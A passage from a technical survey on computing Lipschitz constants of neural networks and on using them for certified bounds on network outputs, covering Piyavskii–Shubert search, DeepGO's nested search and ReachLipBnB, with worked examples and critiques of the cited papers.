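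If we let each a take any value between 0 and 1, we get an ordinary linear program, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. It is much faster to solve, and its answer is still an upper bound. In the example, x = 1.5, a₂ = 0.25 and a₃ = 0.75 satisfy the relaxed constraints and give a slope of 2, which is the largest possible. Jordan and Dimakis note that most solvers can stop LipMIP early and return a valid upper bound.

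The comparison used two kinds of network with about 60 to 70 hidden neurons. One kind separated handwritten 1s from 7s, and its bounds were computed over boxes extending 0.1 from the images. The other had ten inputs and used synthetic data, and its bounds were computed over the whole unit cube. The percentages show how far each bound was above the exact value.

| Method | Digits: time | Digits: excess | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: excess |
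|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | under 0.001 s | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 s | 63% | 0.001 s | 388% |
| LipLP | 0.23 s | 39% | 0.03 s | 362% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | 114% | 2.7 s | 39% |
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |

The regional methods did better than LipSDP on the small boxes but worse on the whole cube. We would expect this if few neurons can switch in a small box and most can in a large one. LipSDP bounds the l2 constant, so some of its overestimate may come from converting that bound to another norm. Estimates from sampled gradients were 42% below the true value on the digits, so they could not serve as certificates.

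Exact values also let researchers study how training affects the constant. In one of Jordan and Dimakis's experiments, training with a penalty on the squared weights, which people often use to keep networks smooth, produced a network with a larger constant than training without a penalty.

### LipBaB and ExLipBaB: exact constants by splitting

LipBaB, which Bhowmick and colleagues published in 2021, computes exact constants in any lp norm by branch and bound. It works for ReLU networks, on a region or on the whole input space. Splittgerber extended it in 2026 to every network made of continuous piecewise linear functions, which include leaky ReLU, GroupSort and max pooling. The extended method, ExLipBaB, keeps a list of regions with an upper bound for each, and repeats these steps:

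1. Take the region with the largest upper bound.
2. Find the first layer with a neuron that can still switch there, and split the region where that neuron switches. The earlier layers are linear on the region, so the boundary is flat.
3. Check which other neurons can no longer switch in each part, and compute a new upper bound from interval matrices.
4. If no neuron in a part can switch, the network is linear there. The norm of its Jacobian is then a lower bound on the constant for the whole region.
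5. Discard every part whose upper bound is no larger than the best lower bound.

On [0, 3], the three-neuron network starts with an upper bound of 3. Splitting the interval at x = 1, where the second neuron switches, lowers this bound to 1. No neuron switches inside [0, 1], and the slope there is exactly 1. On [1, 3] the slope is 1 − 2 + 2s₃, which lies between −1 and 1. The network's constant on [0, 3] is therefore exactly 1, and no further split is needed.

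We can stop at any time and still have valid bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant. The lower bound is the best one found so far, and the upper bound is the larger of that number and the highest upper bound still on the list. We would use the upper bound for a Lipschitz certificate.

ExLipBaB matched the earlier results to more than ten decimal places in l1, l2 and l∞ on all four networks with published LipBaB constants. Splittgerber then computed global l2 constants for networks trained on small tabular datasets. Layer sizes are listed from input to output, and GroupSort uses groups of two.

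| Data and layer sizes | Activation | Product bound | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | GroupSort | 10.41 | 4.49 | 6 min |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | GroupSort | 3.78 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | ReLU | 5.86 | unfinished | over 12 h |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | GroupSort | 6.10 | 4.23 | 6 min |
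| Bicycles, 13-20-16-8-3 | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 11 h |
| Bicycles, 13-20-16-8-3 | GroupSort | 13,145 | unfinished | over 24 h |

The times are hard to predict from the size of the network. Doubling the width of the wine network's hidden layers increased the time for the ReLU version from 37 seconds to more than 12 hours, while the wider GroupSort version took 6 minutes. None of these networks has more than 48 hidden neurons. Splittgerber expects the method to be impractical for all but the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure.

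The constant is much faster to compute over a smaller input region. For the larger GroupSort wine network, restricting every input to [−0.1, 0.1] gave a constant of 3.32 in 5 seconds. With [−0.4, 0.4] it was 4.12 after 136 seconds, and with [−1, 1] it already equaled the global value of 4.23.

Splittgerber also tried starting the search with a lower bound computed from Jacobians at five million points. On one network this greatly reduced the number of regions in memory, but the search took just as many steps.

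### Choosing a method

To bound an objective w over a box, it makes sense to start with the methods that need the least compute, convert their constants to the same norm, and keep the smallest. Converting from l2 to l∞ introduces a factor of √n, which can cancel the advantage of a tighter method. On a small box, a regional method is usually the next one to try. The table lists the methods roughly in order of increasing compute.

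| Method | Norm | Valid on | Certified upper bound | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | any lp | all inputs | yes | deep convolutional networks |
| LipLT | any lp | all inputs | yes, with upper bounds on the norms | convolutional networks with up to ten layers |
| Fast-Lip | any lp | a region | yes | about 60 hidden neurons in 0.002 s |
| Greedy SeqLip | l2 | all inputs | no | large networks, with approximations |
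| ECLipsE-Fast | l2 | all inputs | yes | 100 layers of 160 neurons |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | l2 | a ball | yes | deep fully connected networks |
| LipLP | l1, l∞ | a bounded region | yes | about 60 hidden neurons in 0.2 s |
| LipSDP, diagonal T | l2 | all inputs | yes | 3,000 neurons in one layer in 12 min |
| LipSDP, coupled neurons | l2 | none | no, disproved | not applicable |
| LipMIP | l1, l∞ | a bounded region | yes, exact if it finishes | about 60 hidden neurons in 1 min |
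| ExLipBaB | any lp | a region or all inputs | yes, exact if it finishes | 24 to 48 hidden neurons, from seconds to over a day |

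## Finding the minimum and maximum over one input

With a valid K, a few well-chosen evaluations can bound the network's output on a whole interval. In this section, a single number x varies over an interval [a, b], and K is a Lipschitz constant of w there. The number x can be one input of the network while the others stay fixed, or the position along a straight line through the input space. For example, if we brighten every pixel of an image c by the same amount x, the input is c + x·d, where d is the vector of ones. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the original inputs, K‖d‖ is one for x. The l∞ norm of d is 1, so an l∞ constant for the original inputs also holds for x.

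### The sawtooth under the function

Suppose we evaluate w at a point y. Since w cannot fall faster than K,

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y| for every x in [a, b].

The graph of the right side is an upside-down V with its tip at the evaluated point. People call it a cone because it has that shape when there are two inputs. The evaluation rules out every value below the cone.

After evaluating w at y₁, …, yₙ, we have n cones. The highest one at each x gives the strongest bound there:

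H(x) = max over i of (w(yᵢ) − K|x − yᵢ|).

This function equals w at the evaluated points and never exceeds it elsewhere. Between two neighbouring points it falls with slope −K and then rises with slope K, so its graph looks like the edge of a saw. Its lowest value l is a proved lower bound on the minimum of w. If v is the lowest evaluated value of w, then l ≤ min w ≤ v.

No method that uses only K and these n evaluations can prove a higher lower bound. H is Lipschitz with constant K and equals w at the evaluated points, so w could be H, whose minimum is l. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and colleagues, 2020) states this for the mirrored bound above the function. A better bound needs more evaluations, a smaller K or other information about the network.

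Between two neighbouring evaluated points p < q, only their own two cones matter. A cone from a point further left has already dropped to w(p) or lower by the time it reaches p, and from there it falls at the same rate as the cone from p. The same holds on the right. The lowest point between p and q is therefore where the lines w(p) − K(x − p) and w(q) − K(q − x) cross. Setting them equal gives the position

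y = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K)

and the height

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2.

We call this lowest point a tooth. It lies midway between the two points if their values are equal, and otherwise closer to the point with the lower value.

### The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm

The algorithm always evaluates w next at the lowest tooth, where the proved bound is weakest. For a tolerance ε > 0, it works as follows:

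1. Evaluate w at a and b, and compute the height of the tooth between them.
2. Let l be the height of the lowest tooth and v the lowest value found so far. If v − l ≤ ε, stop and return l as the certificate.
3. Otherwise, find the neighbouring points p and q on either side of the lowest tooth, and evaluate w at the tooth's position y.
4. Replace that tooth with two new ones, between p and y and between y and q. Return to step 2.

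The value l is a lower bound on the minimum at every step, so we can stop early and still use it. We cannot use v as the certificate because it is only an upper bound on the minimum. As printed, the algorithm of Ruan and colleagues returns the value of w at the lowest tooth, which is not a lower bound either.

The new heights have a simple form. The cone from p drops from w(p) to z on its way to y, so w(p) − z = K(y − p). Substituting this into the height formula for the interval from p to y gives

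new height = (z + w(y))/2,

and the interval from y to q gives the same result. Both new teeth therefore lie halfway between the old tooth and the value we have just computed.

Most later work cites the account in Piyavskii's *A certain algorithm for seeking the absolute extremum of a function* (1972). Vanderbei's *Extension of Piyavskii's Algorithm to Continuous Global Optimization* (1997) traces the algorithm to a 1967 paper by Piyavskii and mentions that Timonov rediscovered it in 1977. Shubert published the same algorithm independently in 1972, which is why it carries both names, according to *Low Regret Binary Sampling Method for Efficient Global Optimization of Univariate Functions* (2022).

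### The minimum of the three-neuron network

The three-neuron network on [0, 3] has w(0) = 0 and w(3) = 1, and its best constant is K = 1. After these two evaluations, the only tooth has height

z = (0 + 1)/2 − 3/2 = −1

and position y = 1.5 − 1/2 = 1. The lower bound is −1 and the lowest value found is 0, so the gap is 1.

The third evaluation is w(1) = 1. Both new teeth have height (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so l = 0. We already know w(0) = 0, so v = 0 too. The gap is zero, so we have proved with three evaluations that the minimum on [0, 3] is exactly 0.

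The tooth between 1 and 3 is at x = 2, where w does equal 0. The search never had to evaluate that point, because with K = 1, a function that equals 1 at both x = 1 and x = 3 cannot fall below 0 between them.

### The maximum

To find the maximum we can search for the minimum of −w, which has the same Lipschitz constant. Equivalently, we can turn the cones upside down and use the lowest one at each x:

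w(x) ≤ min over i of (w(yᵢ) + K|x − yᵢ|).

The highest point of this bound between p and q, which we will call a peak, has position and height

y = (p + q)/2 + (w(q) − w(p))/(2K) and (w(p) + w(q))/2 + K(q − p)/2.

The next evaluation goes to the highest peak, and the search stops when that peak is at most ε above the highest value found.

For the three-neuron network with K = 1, the values at 0 and 3 give an upper bound that peaks at height 2 at x = 2. The third evaluation gives w(2) = 0, so the two new peaks both have height (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The network's output therefore can't exceed 1 on this interval, and since w(3) = 1, the maximum is exactly 1.

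The two searches share the evaluations at 0 and 3, so four evaluations in total prove that the network's range on [0, 3] is exactly [0, 1]. The single evaluation at 1.5 proved only that the range lies within [−1, 2].

Vanderbei gives the correct position of the peak when introducing the method, but reverses the sign of the second term in the algorithm itself. With the wrong sign, the third evaluation in this example is at 1 instead of 2. The bound then stays at 2, and a fourth evaluation is needed. The height formula is still correct, so the error slows the search but the bounds remain true.

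### What a looser constant costs

For the three-neuron network, earlier methods gave K = 3 when they ignored the biases, and the l2 product bound was 5.20. The next table shows the results of repeating the search for the minimum with these constants, and the number of evaluations an evenly spaced grid would need to guarantee the same tolerance. The bottom of a tooth between p and q is at most K(q − p)/2 below the lower of the network's outputs at p and q, so a grid with spacing 2ε/K guarantees a tolerance of ε.

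| K | Bound after 2 evaluations | Bound after 3 | Evaluations for ε = 0.1 | Even grid for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | −4 | −1.67 | 17 | 46 |
| 5.20 | −7.30 | −3.35 | 29 | 79 |

With K = 3, the first tooth is at x = 4/3, where w = 2/3. The new teeth have height (−4 + 2/3)/2 = −5/3, or about −1.67. With K = 5.20, the first tooth is at about 1.40, where w is about 0.60, and the new teeth have height (−7.30 + 0.60)/2 = −3.35. All these bounds are valid, but after three evaluations the ones from the looser constants are still far below the minimum.

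The lower bound need not rise at every step, although Ruan and colleagues claim that it does. In the search with K = 3, there are two teeth at −1.67 after the third evaluation. The fourth evaluation removes one of them, but the other keeps the bound at −1.67. The fifth removes the second tooth and raises the bound to −0.78.

Hansen, Jaumard and Lu (1991), in *On the Number of Iterations of Piyavskii's Global Optimization Algorithm*, analysed how the number of evaluations depends on the function and on K. The first version of the paper by Bouttier and colleagues, by Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), restates one of their results for a search that starts from a single point. In terms of the minimum, the number of evaluations is at most

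1 + (2K₀ / ln(1 + K₀/K)) × ∫ dx / (w(x) − min w + ε),

where K₀ is the best constant, K is the constant we use, and the integral runs over [a, b]. When K is much larger than K₀, the factor in front of the integral is close to 2K, so the bound grows in proportion to K. The integral is large when w stays near its minimum over much of the interval. For the three-neuron network with ε = 0.1, the integral is 3 ln 11 ≈ 7.19, and the formula allows up to 21, 51 and 82 evaluations for the three constants in the table. The actual searches took 3, 17 and 29.

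### Why the search always stops

While the gap exceeds ε, each new point lies more than ε/K from every earlier one. To prove this, let y be the next point and yᵢ any earlier point. The sawtooth has height l at y, and it is at least as high as the cone from yᵢ, so

l ≥ w(yᵢ) − K|y − yᵢ| ≥ v − K|y − yᵢ|.

The second inequality holds because v is the lowest value found. Rearranging gives K|y − yᵢ| ≥ v − l, and v − l > ε because the search has not stopped. Therefore |y − yᵢ| > ε/K.

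If N points with this spacing fit into [a, b], the N − 1 gaps between neighbours add up to at most b − a, so N is less than K(b − a)/ε + 1. With K = 3 and ε = 0.1, the search on [0, 3] makes at most 90 evaluations. A cruder version of the argument, with a spacing of ε/(2K), gives a bound about twice as large. Bouttier and colleagues prove the same spacing for any number of inputs. They also point out that it holds for every ε at once, because the choice of points does not depend on ε.

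The spacing proof does not assume that K is valid, so a search with too small a K also stops, but its lower bound may be false. This can happen when software estimates K from the evaluations during the search, as Ruan and colleagues suggest.

Ruan and colleagues' convergence proof has two gaps. First, they show that the lower bounds increase and never exceed the minimum, and conclude that the bounds converge to it. Such a sequence does converge, but its limit may be below the minimum. For example, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … never exceeds 2 but converges to 1. Second, they assume that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole interval, and conclude from this that the lowest value found must approach the minimum.

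The points cannot fill the interval unless w is constant. Suppose an evaluation at yᵢ gives a value Δ above the minimum. At any later point y, the sawtooth has height l ≤ min w, and the cone from yᵢ is no higher than the sawtooth, so y is at least Δ/K away from yᵢ. In the search with K = 3, one evaluation is at x ≈ 0.93, where w is also about 0.93, and no later evaluation can come within 0.31 of that point.

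The spacing argument fixes the proof without either assumption. For every ε > 0, the gap between l and v falls to ε or less after finitely many evaluations. The minimum always lies between them, so both converge to it.

The running time grows only linearly with the length of the interval, because the spacing between points limits how many fit. Ruan and colleagues also give this bound, but their argument is not enough to prove it. They argue that each split raises the tooth by more than ε/2, because the new value is more than ε above the tooth. But each split also replaces one tooth with two, so under this restriction alone the number of teeth could double at every level and grow exponentially.

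### Proving a minimum can take longer than finding it

In the search with K = 3, the first evaluation gives w(0) = 0, which is already the minimum. The other 16 evaluations only prove that no lower value exists.

The difference in effort between finding the minimum and proving it is largest for a constant function. Any single evaluation finds the minimum, but proving it requires ruling out a dip deeper than ε between every pair of neighbouring points. For a constant function on [0, 3] with K = 3 and ε = 0.1, the search halves every interval until each is at most 0.067 long, which takes 65 evaluations. An even grid needs only 46, because repeated halving makes the intervals shorter than necessary. Certifying the minimum of a flat function takes far more evaluations when there are several inputs.

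Some users need the proof as well as the best value found. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, mention a function from nuclear engineering whose higher values mean greater danger. A safety authority may require a guaranteed upper bound on its value.

A grid can need fewer evaluations than Piyavskii's algorithm on a constant function, but no method needs fewer by a large factor on any function of one variable. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu proved that if the best possible algorithm needs n evaluations, Piyavskii's algorithm needs at most 2n + 1 to bring its bound within ε of the true optimum, and at most 4n + 1 to also find a point whose value is within ε of it. Some functions reach these limits, so the factors 2 and 4 cannot be improved.

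The evaluations also concentrate at inputs where the function is close to its optimum. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert Algorithm in Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) adds up the distances between the evaluated values and the optimum. With one input, this total stays below a constant however many evaluations the search makes, so the average distance falls towards zero.

### Continuous functions with no Lipschitz constant

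Vanderbei extended the search to every continuous function on a closed interval, including those with no Lipschitz constant. For such a function, every e > 0 has a finite K with

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K|x − y| + e for all x and y.

We can then run the same search with every cone lowered by e, as long as the tolerance ε is larger than e. The extra term accounts for the steep parts of the function.

The function √x on [0, 1] has no Lipschitz constant, but it satisfies this condition with K = 1/(4e). For e = 0.05, K = 5 is enough. A smaller e lowers the cones less but requires a larger K. The spacing between evaluations becomes (ε − e)/K, so the search still stops. A hard threshold does not satisfy the condition for any K when e < 1, because its output jumps.

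Bouttier and colleagues weaken the assumption differently. The lower bound is true as long as the Lipschitz inequality holds between the minimum point and every other point, so the function can be discontinuous elsewhere. This rarely helps for a neural network, because we have to prove K before we know where the minimum is.

### Every value in between occurs

Ruan and colleagues call the task reachability analysis, because the minimum and maximum also determine which outputs the network can produce. A Lipschitz function is continuous, so on a closed interval it reaches its minimum, its maximum and, by the intermediate value theorem, every value between them. The three-neuron network's outputs on [0, 3] are therefore exactly the numbers from 0 to 1.

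The argument also works for a box of many inputs, because the straight segment between a minimum point and a maximum point stays inside the box and w is continuous along it. If class A has the highest score at one input and class B has the highest score at another, then A and B have equal scores somewhere on the segment between them, though a third class may score higher there.

We can use repeated halving to find an input that produces a chosen value. To reach 0.3 with the three-neuron network, we start from w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The midpoint gives w(0.5) = 0.5, which is too high, so we keep [0, 0.5]. Its midpoint gives 0.25, which is too low, so we keep [0.25, 0.5]. After k steps the remaining interval has length 1/2ᵏ. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, every output on that interval is within K/2ᵏ of the target.

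Some values between the computed bounds l and u may never occur, although Ruan and colleagues describe the whole interval as reachable. For example, the search with K = 3 stops with l ≈ −0.06, but the network never outputs −0.05. Every value between the lowest and highest outputs found is certain to occur, and no value outside [l, u] can. This leaves a strip at each end, no wider than ε, where values may or may not occur.

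## Searching over several inputs

In the search over one input, each tooth lies between two evaluated points, so a short formula gives its position and height. With several inputs, a tooth can lie where the cones of many points meet, and finding the lowest tooth is itself a hard optimisation problem. Nested search avoids this problem by running many searches over a single input, while branch and bound divides the region into boxes and uses one cone for each box.

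### Nested search

Suppose w has two inputs. For each value of x₁, let

φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂).

The lowest value of φ is the minimum of w over the whole box. Since φ has only one input, we can search it with cones as before. To evaluate φ at a point, this outer search fixes x₁ there and runs an inner search over x₂.

Ruan and colleagues built their tool, DeepGO, on this idea. For n inputs they define φₙ = w and

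φₖ(x₁, …, xₖ) = min over xₖ₊₁ of φₖ₊₁(x₁, …, xₖ₊₁).

The innermost search evaluates the network. The result of each search is then a single value of the function one level up.

Minimising over one input after another takes much less computation than nested search, but it can miss the minimum. For example, on the unit square, the function w = 3|x₁ − x₂| − x₁ − x₂ has its minimum at w(1, 1) = −2. A search that starts from (0, 0) and changes one input at a time never leaves that point, because raising either input alone by t raises w from 0 to 2t. Nested search finds the minimum because it looks for the best x₂ again at every x₁ it tries. The long version of Ruan and colleagues' paper argues that the verification problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The argument relies on guessing an order for the inputs and then optimising them one at a time, which fails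 on this example.

### The constant and the errors at each level

The outer search needs a Lipschitz constant for φ, and any K that is valid for w will do. Let a and b be two values of x₁, and let y be the x₂ at which w(b, x₂) is lowest. Then

φ(a) ≤ w(a, y) ≤ w(b, y) + K|a − b| = φ(b) + K|a − b|.

Swapping a and b gives the same inequality in the other direction, so φ is Lipschitz with constant K. Repeating the argument extends this result to every level.

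The two points (a, y) and (b, y) differ in only one input, so their distance is |a − b| in the l1, l2 and l∞ norms. We can therefore use a Lipschitz constant for any of these norms. The smallest l1 constant is the largest partial derivative in absolute value, which is never larger than the smallest constant for l2 or l∞.

An inner search stops at a tolerance, so it returns a lower bound and a best value for φ instead of the exact number. The outer cones have to start from the lower bounds, because the best values can lie above φ and using them could make the final bound false.

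An example shows how errors pass from the inner level to the outer one. Let w = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ in [0, 4] and x₂ in [0, 3]. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes w, and K = 1 is valid in all three norms. The minimum is 0, at (0, 0). We set the tolerance to 1 at both levels.

- At x₁ = 0, the inner function is x₂. Its values at the two ends are 0 and 3, and the tooth between them has height 0, so φ(0) = 0 exactly.
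- At x₁ = 4, the inner function is 4 everywhere. The first tooth has height 2.5, which is 1.5 below the best value, so the search also evaluates x₂ = 1.5. The new teeth have height 3.25, and the search stops with 3.25 ≤ φ(4) ≤ 4.

The outer tooth between 0 and 4 then has height (0 + 3.25)/2 − 4/2 = −0.375. This is within 1 of the lowest inner bound, so the outer search stops too. Five evaluations prove that the minimum lies between −0.375 and 0. The exact value φ(4) = 4 would have given a tooth of height 0, so the inner error of 0.75 lowered the outer bound by half as much.

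The height of an outer tooth depends on the average of two inner bounds, so inner errors of at most ε lower it by at most ε. The outer search adds its own tolerance, so with n levels and a tolerance of ε at each, the final gap is at most nε. A tolerance of ε/n per level therefore keeps the final gap within ε. Ruan and colleagues also prove that the error grows only linearly with the number of levels. In their version, the inner values may be too high or too low, so the outer lower bound becomes a certificate only after we subtract the largest possible inner error.

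Inner errors can also make two neighbouring lower bounds differ by more than K times the distance between their points, in which case the formula for the tooth's position gives a value outside the interval. We fix this by raising the lower of the two bounds until it meets the cone from the other. The raised value is still a valid bound, because φ cannot fall below that cone.

### The cost of nesting

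If every search makes m evaluations, a search over two inputs evaluates the network m² times, because each outer evaluation is a full inner search. A search over n inputs evaluates it mⁿ times. Suppose eight inputs vary between 0 and 1, the network's output is constant, K = 1 and the tolerance is 0.05 per level. Each search halves its interval four times, which takes 17 evaluations, so the full search takes 17⁸, or about 7 billion, evaluations.

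Some of this work is unnecessary. In the example above, two evaluations at x₁ = 4 were already enough to prove that φ(4) ≥ 2.5. With that bound, the outer tooth would have had height −0.75, which is close enough to stop. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that keeps all the one-input searches open, scores each, and always continues the one with the highest score.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, present a successor, DeepAgn, which uses the same nested scheme. They found that its running time grew exponentially with the number of pixels allowed to vary. DeepAgn also looks for the largest distance at which a prediction stays safe, by repeatedly halving an interval of distances and running the full search at each midpoint. They applied it to a sound classifier, varying seven of its 8,000 input values. They describe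 the network as safe at a distance of 0.2 and unsafe at 0.3, but give the exact maximum safe distance as 0.1591. These statements contradict each other if they refer to the same recording and norm.

### DeepGO's experiments

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two tools for ReLU networks. SHERLOCK combines gradient search with mixed-integer programming, and Reluplex is a logic-based solver. The test networks have two inputs, each between 0 and 10, and one output.

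| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 838 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 478 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 588 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO averaged about 5 seconds and SHERLOCK about 183, which gives the reported 36-fold speedup. Nearly all of that gain comes from two of the six networks. On the other four, DeepGO was 1.4 to 4.8 times as fast.

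The comparison is also indirect, because the tools ran with different weights and on different computers. Ruan and colleagues copied the competing tools' times from the paper that introduced SHERLOCK and trained their own six networks on that paper's data. The hardware favoured the competing tools, which ran on a 23-core workstation, while DeepGO ran in Matlab on a laptop. The exact speedup therefore means little, but the results show that a two-input search can take seconds even with 1,000 neurons.

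Ruan and colleagues say that DeepGO's performance does not depend on the size of the network. The number of evaluations depends on K, the tolerance and the inputs, and the number of neurons affects it only through K. But each evaluation is a pass through the network, which takes longer for a larger network.

The second set of experiments used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues chose 20 images and four groups of eight pixels, which gave 560 combinations of network, image and group. In each search, they let the pixels in one group take any brightness. They set ε = 0.05. They report no running times for these searches.

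No network was safe on every combination. Two of the four groups were more fragile than the others across the networks, so safety depended on which pixels were changed as well as on the network. For one image of a 9, changing a single group made five of the seven networks classify it as an 8. Anyone can confirm each of these failures by running the altered image through the network, so the failures hold whatever K the search used.

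The safe results depend on K and on the accumulated error. DeepGO estimates K from its own evaluations, which doesn't prove that K is valid. Ruan and colleagues also don't say whether 0.05 is the tolerance for the whole search or for each level. For the handwritten 0 whose confidence stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, an error of 0.05 at each of the eight levels could add up to 0.4. The guaranteed minimum would then be only 34.36%, too low to show that the network always chooses "0". The best network on the 9 had a reported minimum of 94.2%, so its guaranteed minimum would still be 54.2%.

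### Branch and bound on boxes

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, treat all the inputs together. Each box gets the bound that follows from one evaluation at its centre c. With an l2 constant K, that bound is

w(c) − K × (half the diagonal).

The search works as follows:

1. Evaluate w at the centre of the starting box and compute the box's bound.
2. Let l be the lowest bound among the remaining boxes and v the lowest value found so far. If v − l ≤ ε, stop and return l.
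3. Otherwise, take the box with the lowest bound, cut it in half across its longest side, and compute a bound for each half.
4. Discard every box whose bound is above v, and return to step 2.

Cutting the longest side shortens the diagonal the most. A discarded box cannot contain the minimum, because every value in it is higher than one we have already found. We need to compute the constant only once for each objective, since a K that is valid on the starting box is valid on every part of it.

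The search always stops because it splits only boxes whose diagonal exceeds 2ε/K, and repeated halving can produce only finitely many of these. If a box's diagonal is at most 2ε/K, the value at its centre is at most ε above its bound. When such a box has the lowest bound, v − l ≤ ε and the search ends before splitting it.

For a yes-or-no question, we can often stop sooner, because l or v may settle it while the gap between them is still wide.

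### Two splits by hand

We can use w = max(x₁, x₂) again, with x₁ in [0, 4], x₂ in [0, 3] and K = 1. The starting box has a diagonal of 5 and its centre is (2, 1.5), where w = 2. The first bound is therefore 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

The longest side runs along x₁, so the first split is at x₁ = 2. Both halves have half-diagonals of about 1.803. The second split divides the left half, which has the lower bound, at x₂ = 1.5. The two new boxes have half-diagonals of 1.25.

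| Box | Value at centre | Bound | After the second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 4] × [0, 3] | 2 | −0.5 | already split |
| [0, 2] × [0, 3] | 1.5 | −0.303 | already split |
| [2, 4] × [0, 3] | 3 | 1.197 | discarded |
| [0, 2] × [0, 1.5] | 1 | −0.25 | kept |
| [0, 2] × [1.5, 3] | 2.25 | 1 | cannot improve on 1 |

After the first split, the lowest value found is 1.5, which is above the right half's bound of 1.197, so we have to keep that half. After the second split, the lowest value is 1, which is below that bound, so we can discard the right half. The upper-left box has a bound of exactly 1, so it can't contain a lower value. After five evaluations, we know that the minimum lies between −0.25 and 1, and we only need to search one more box.

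The nested search got closer with five evaluations, but partly by luck, because it starts at the ends of each interval and the minimum happens to be in a corner.

The choice of norm affects these bounds too. In the l∞ norm, every point of a box is within half the box's longest side of its centre. This function's l∞ constant is also 1, so the starting box alone gives the bound 2 − 2 = 0, which is the true minimum. The l2 bound may be better for other functions, so if we have both constants, we can compute both bounds for each box and keep the higher one.

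Entesari and colleagues also tighten the bounds without changing K. A box's parent contains it, so the parent's bound is also valid for the box. They also cut the box into smaller pieces, bound each piece and take the lowest of these bounds. The refined bound is the highest of the box's own bound, its parent's bound and the one from the pieces.

### From output bounds to reachable sets

The reachable set of a network with several outputs is the set of output vectors it can produce from inputs in the box. If c is a fixed vector and the minimum of c · f(x) over the box is at least l, the reachable set lies in the half-space where c · y ≥ l. Repeating the search for several directions c encloses the set in a polygon, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Entesari and colleagues did this for a network that maps two joint angles of a robot arm to the position of its hand, first with four directions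 and then with 60.

The same method can follow a machine over time. Suppose its state at step t is a vector xₜ, such as its position and velocity. A network f reads the state and outputs a control, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B f(xₜ),

where the matrices A and B describe the machine. Starting from a box of possible states, we search for the minimum and maximum of each entry of the next state. The results form a new box, which becomes the starting region for the following step. If none of these boxes touches a forbidden region and the last one lies inside the goal, every starting state in the original box is safe and reaches the goal.

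The objective has to include the machine and the controller together. Take a machine with xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u and a controller that outputs u = −xₜ/2. If x lies in [−1, 1], the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If we bound the control separately, we get u in [−0.5, 0.5] and can only conclude that the next state lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the separate bounds allow values up to about 58, although the state's magnitude is actually below 0.001. Entesari and colleagues therefore extend LipSDP to compute a Lipschitz constant for the combined map. In this example that constant is 1/2, while adding the constants of the two parts gives 3/2.

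They also rotate the boxes. To choose the axes at each step, they simulate several runs and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. The simulated runs affect only how tightly the box fits. Any set of perpendicular axes gives a valid enclosure, because the searches prove the limits along each axis.

### The double integrator and the quadrotor

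The double integrator is a standard test system with two state variables, position and velocity, and a control that sets the acceleration. Entesari and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons to control it and computed reachable sets for five steps. Each step requires a minimum and a maximum for each variable, so there are 20 searches. The table shows the total number of branches and the average running time over 100 runs.

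| Version | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 1,100; 0.99 s | 4,300; 1.20 s | 8,800; 1.52 s |
| With bound refinement | 500; 1.06 s | 2,300; 1.57 s | 5,200; 2.38 s |
| Network trained to a lower constant | 200; 0.95 s | 1,500; 1.06 s | 2,900; 1.23 s |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller increased the number of branches in the original search only eightfold. The 7,700 extra branches took about half a second, so most of the time at ε = 0.1 must have gone into work that doesn't depend on the number of branches, including solving a semidefinite program for each constant. Two earlier methods, Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds on the same system, but neither lets the user choose a tolerance.

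At ε = 0.001, bound refinement removed 41% of the branches but increased the running time by 57%. It saves memory because fewer boxes stay on the list, but it requires more evaluations per box. On a network this small, the memory saved was not worth the extra time.

Training for a lower constant reduced both the number of branches and the time. It also produced a different network with different reachable sets, so the last row doesn't show a better way to analyse the original one. But if we can choose the controller, training it this way can reduce the computation needed for the later proof.

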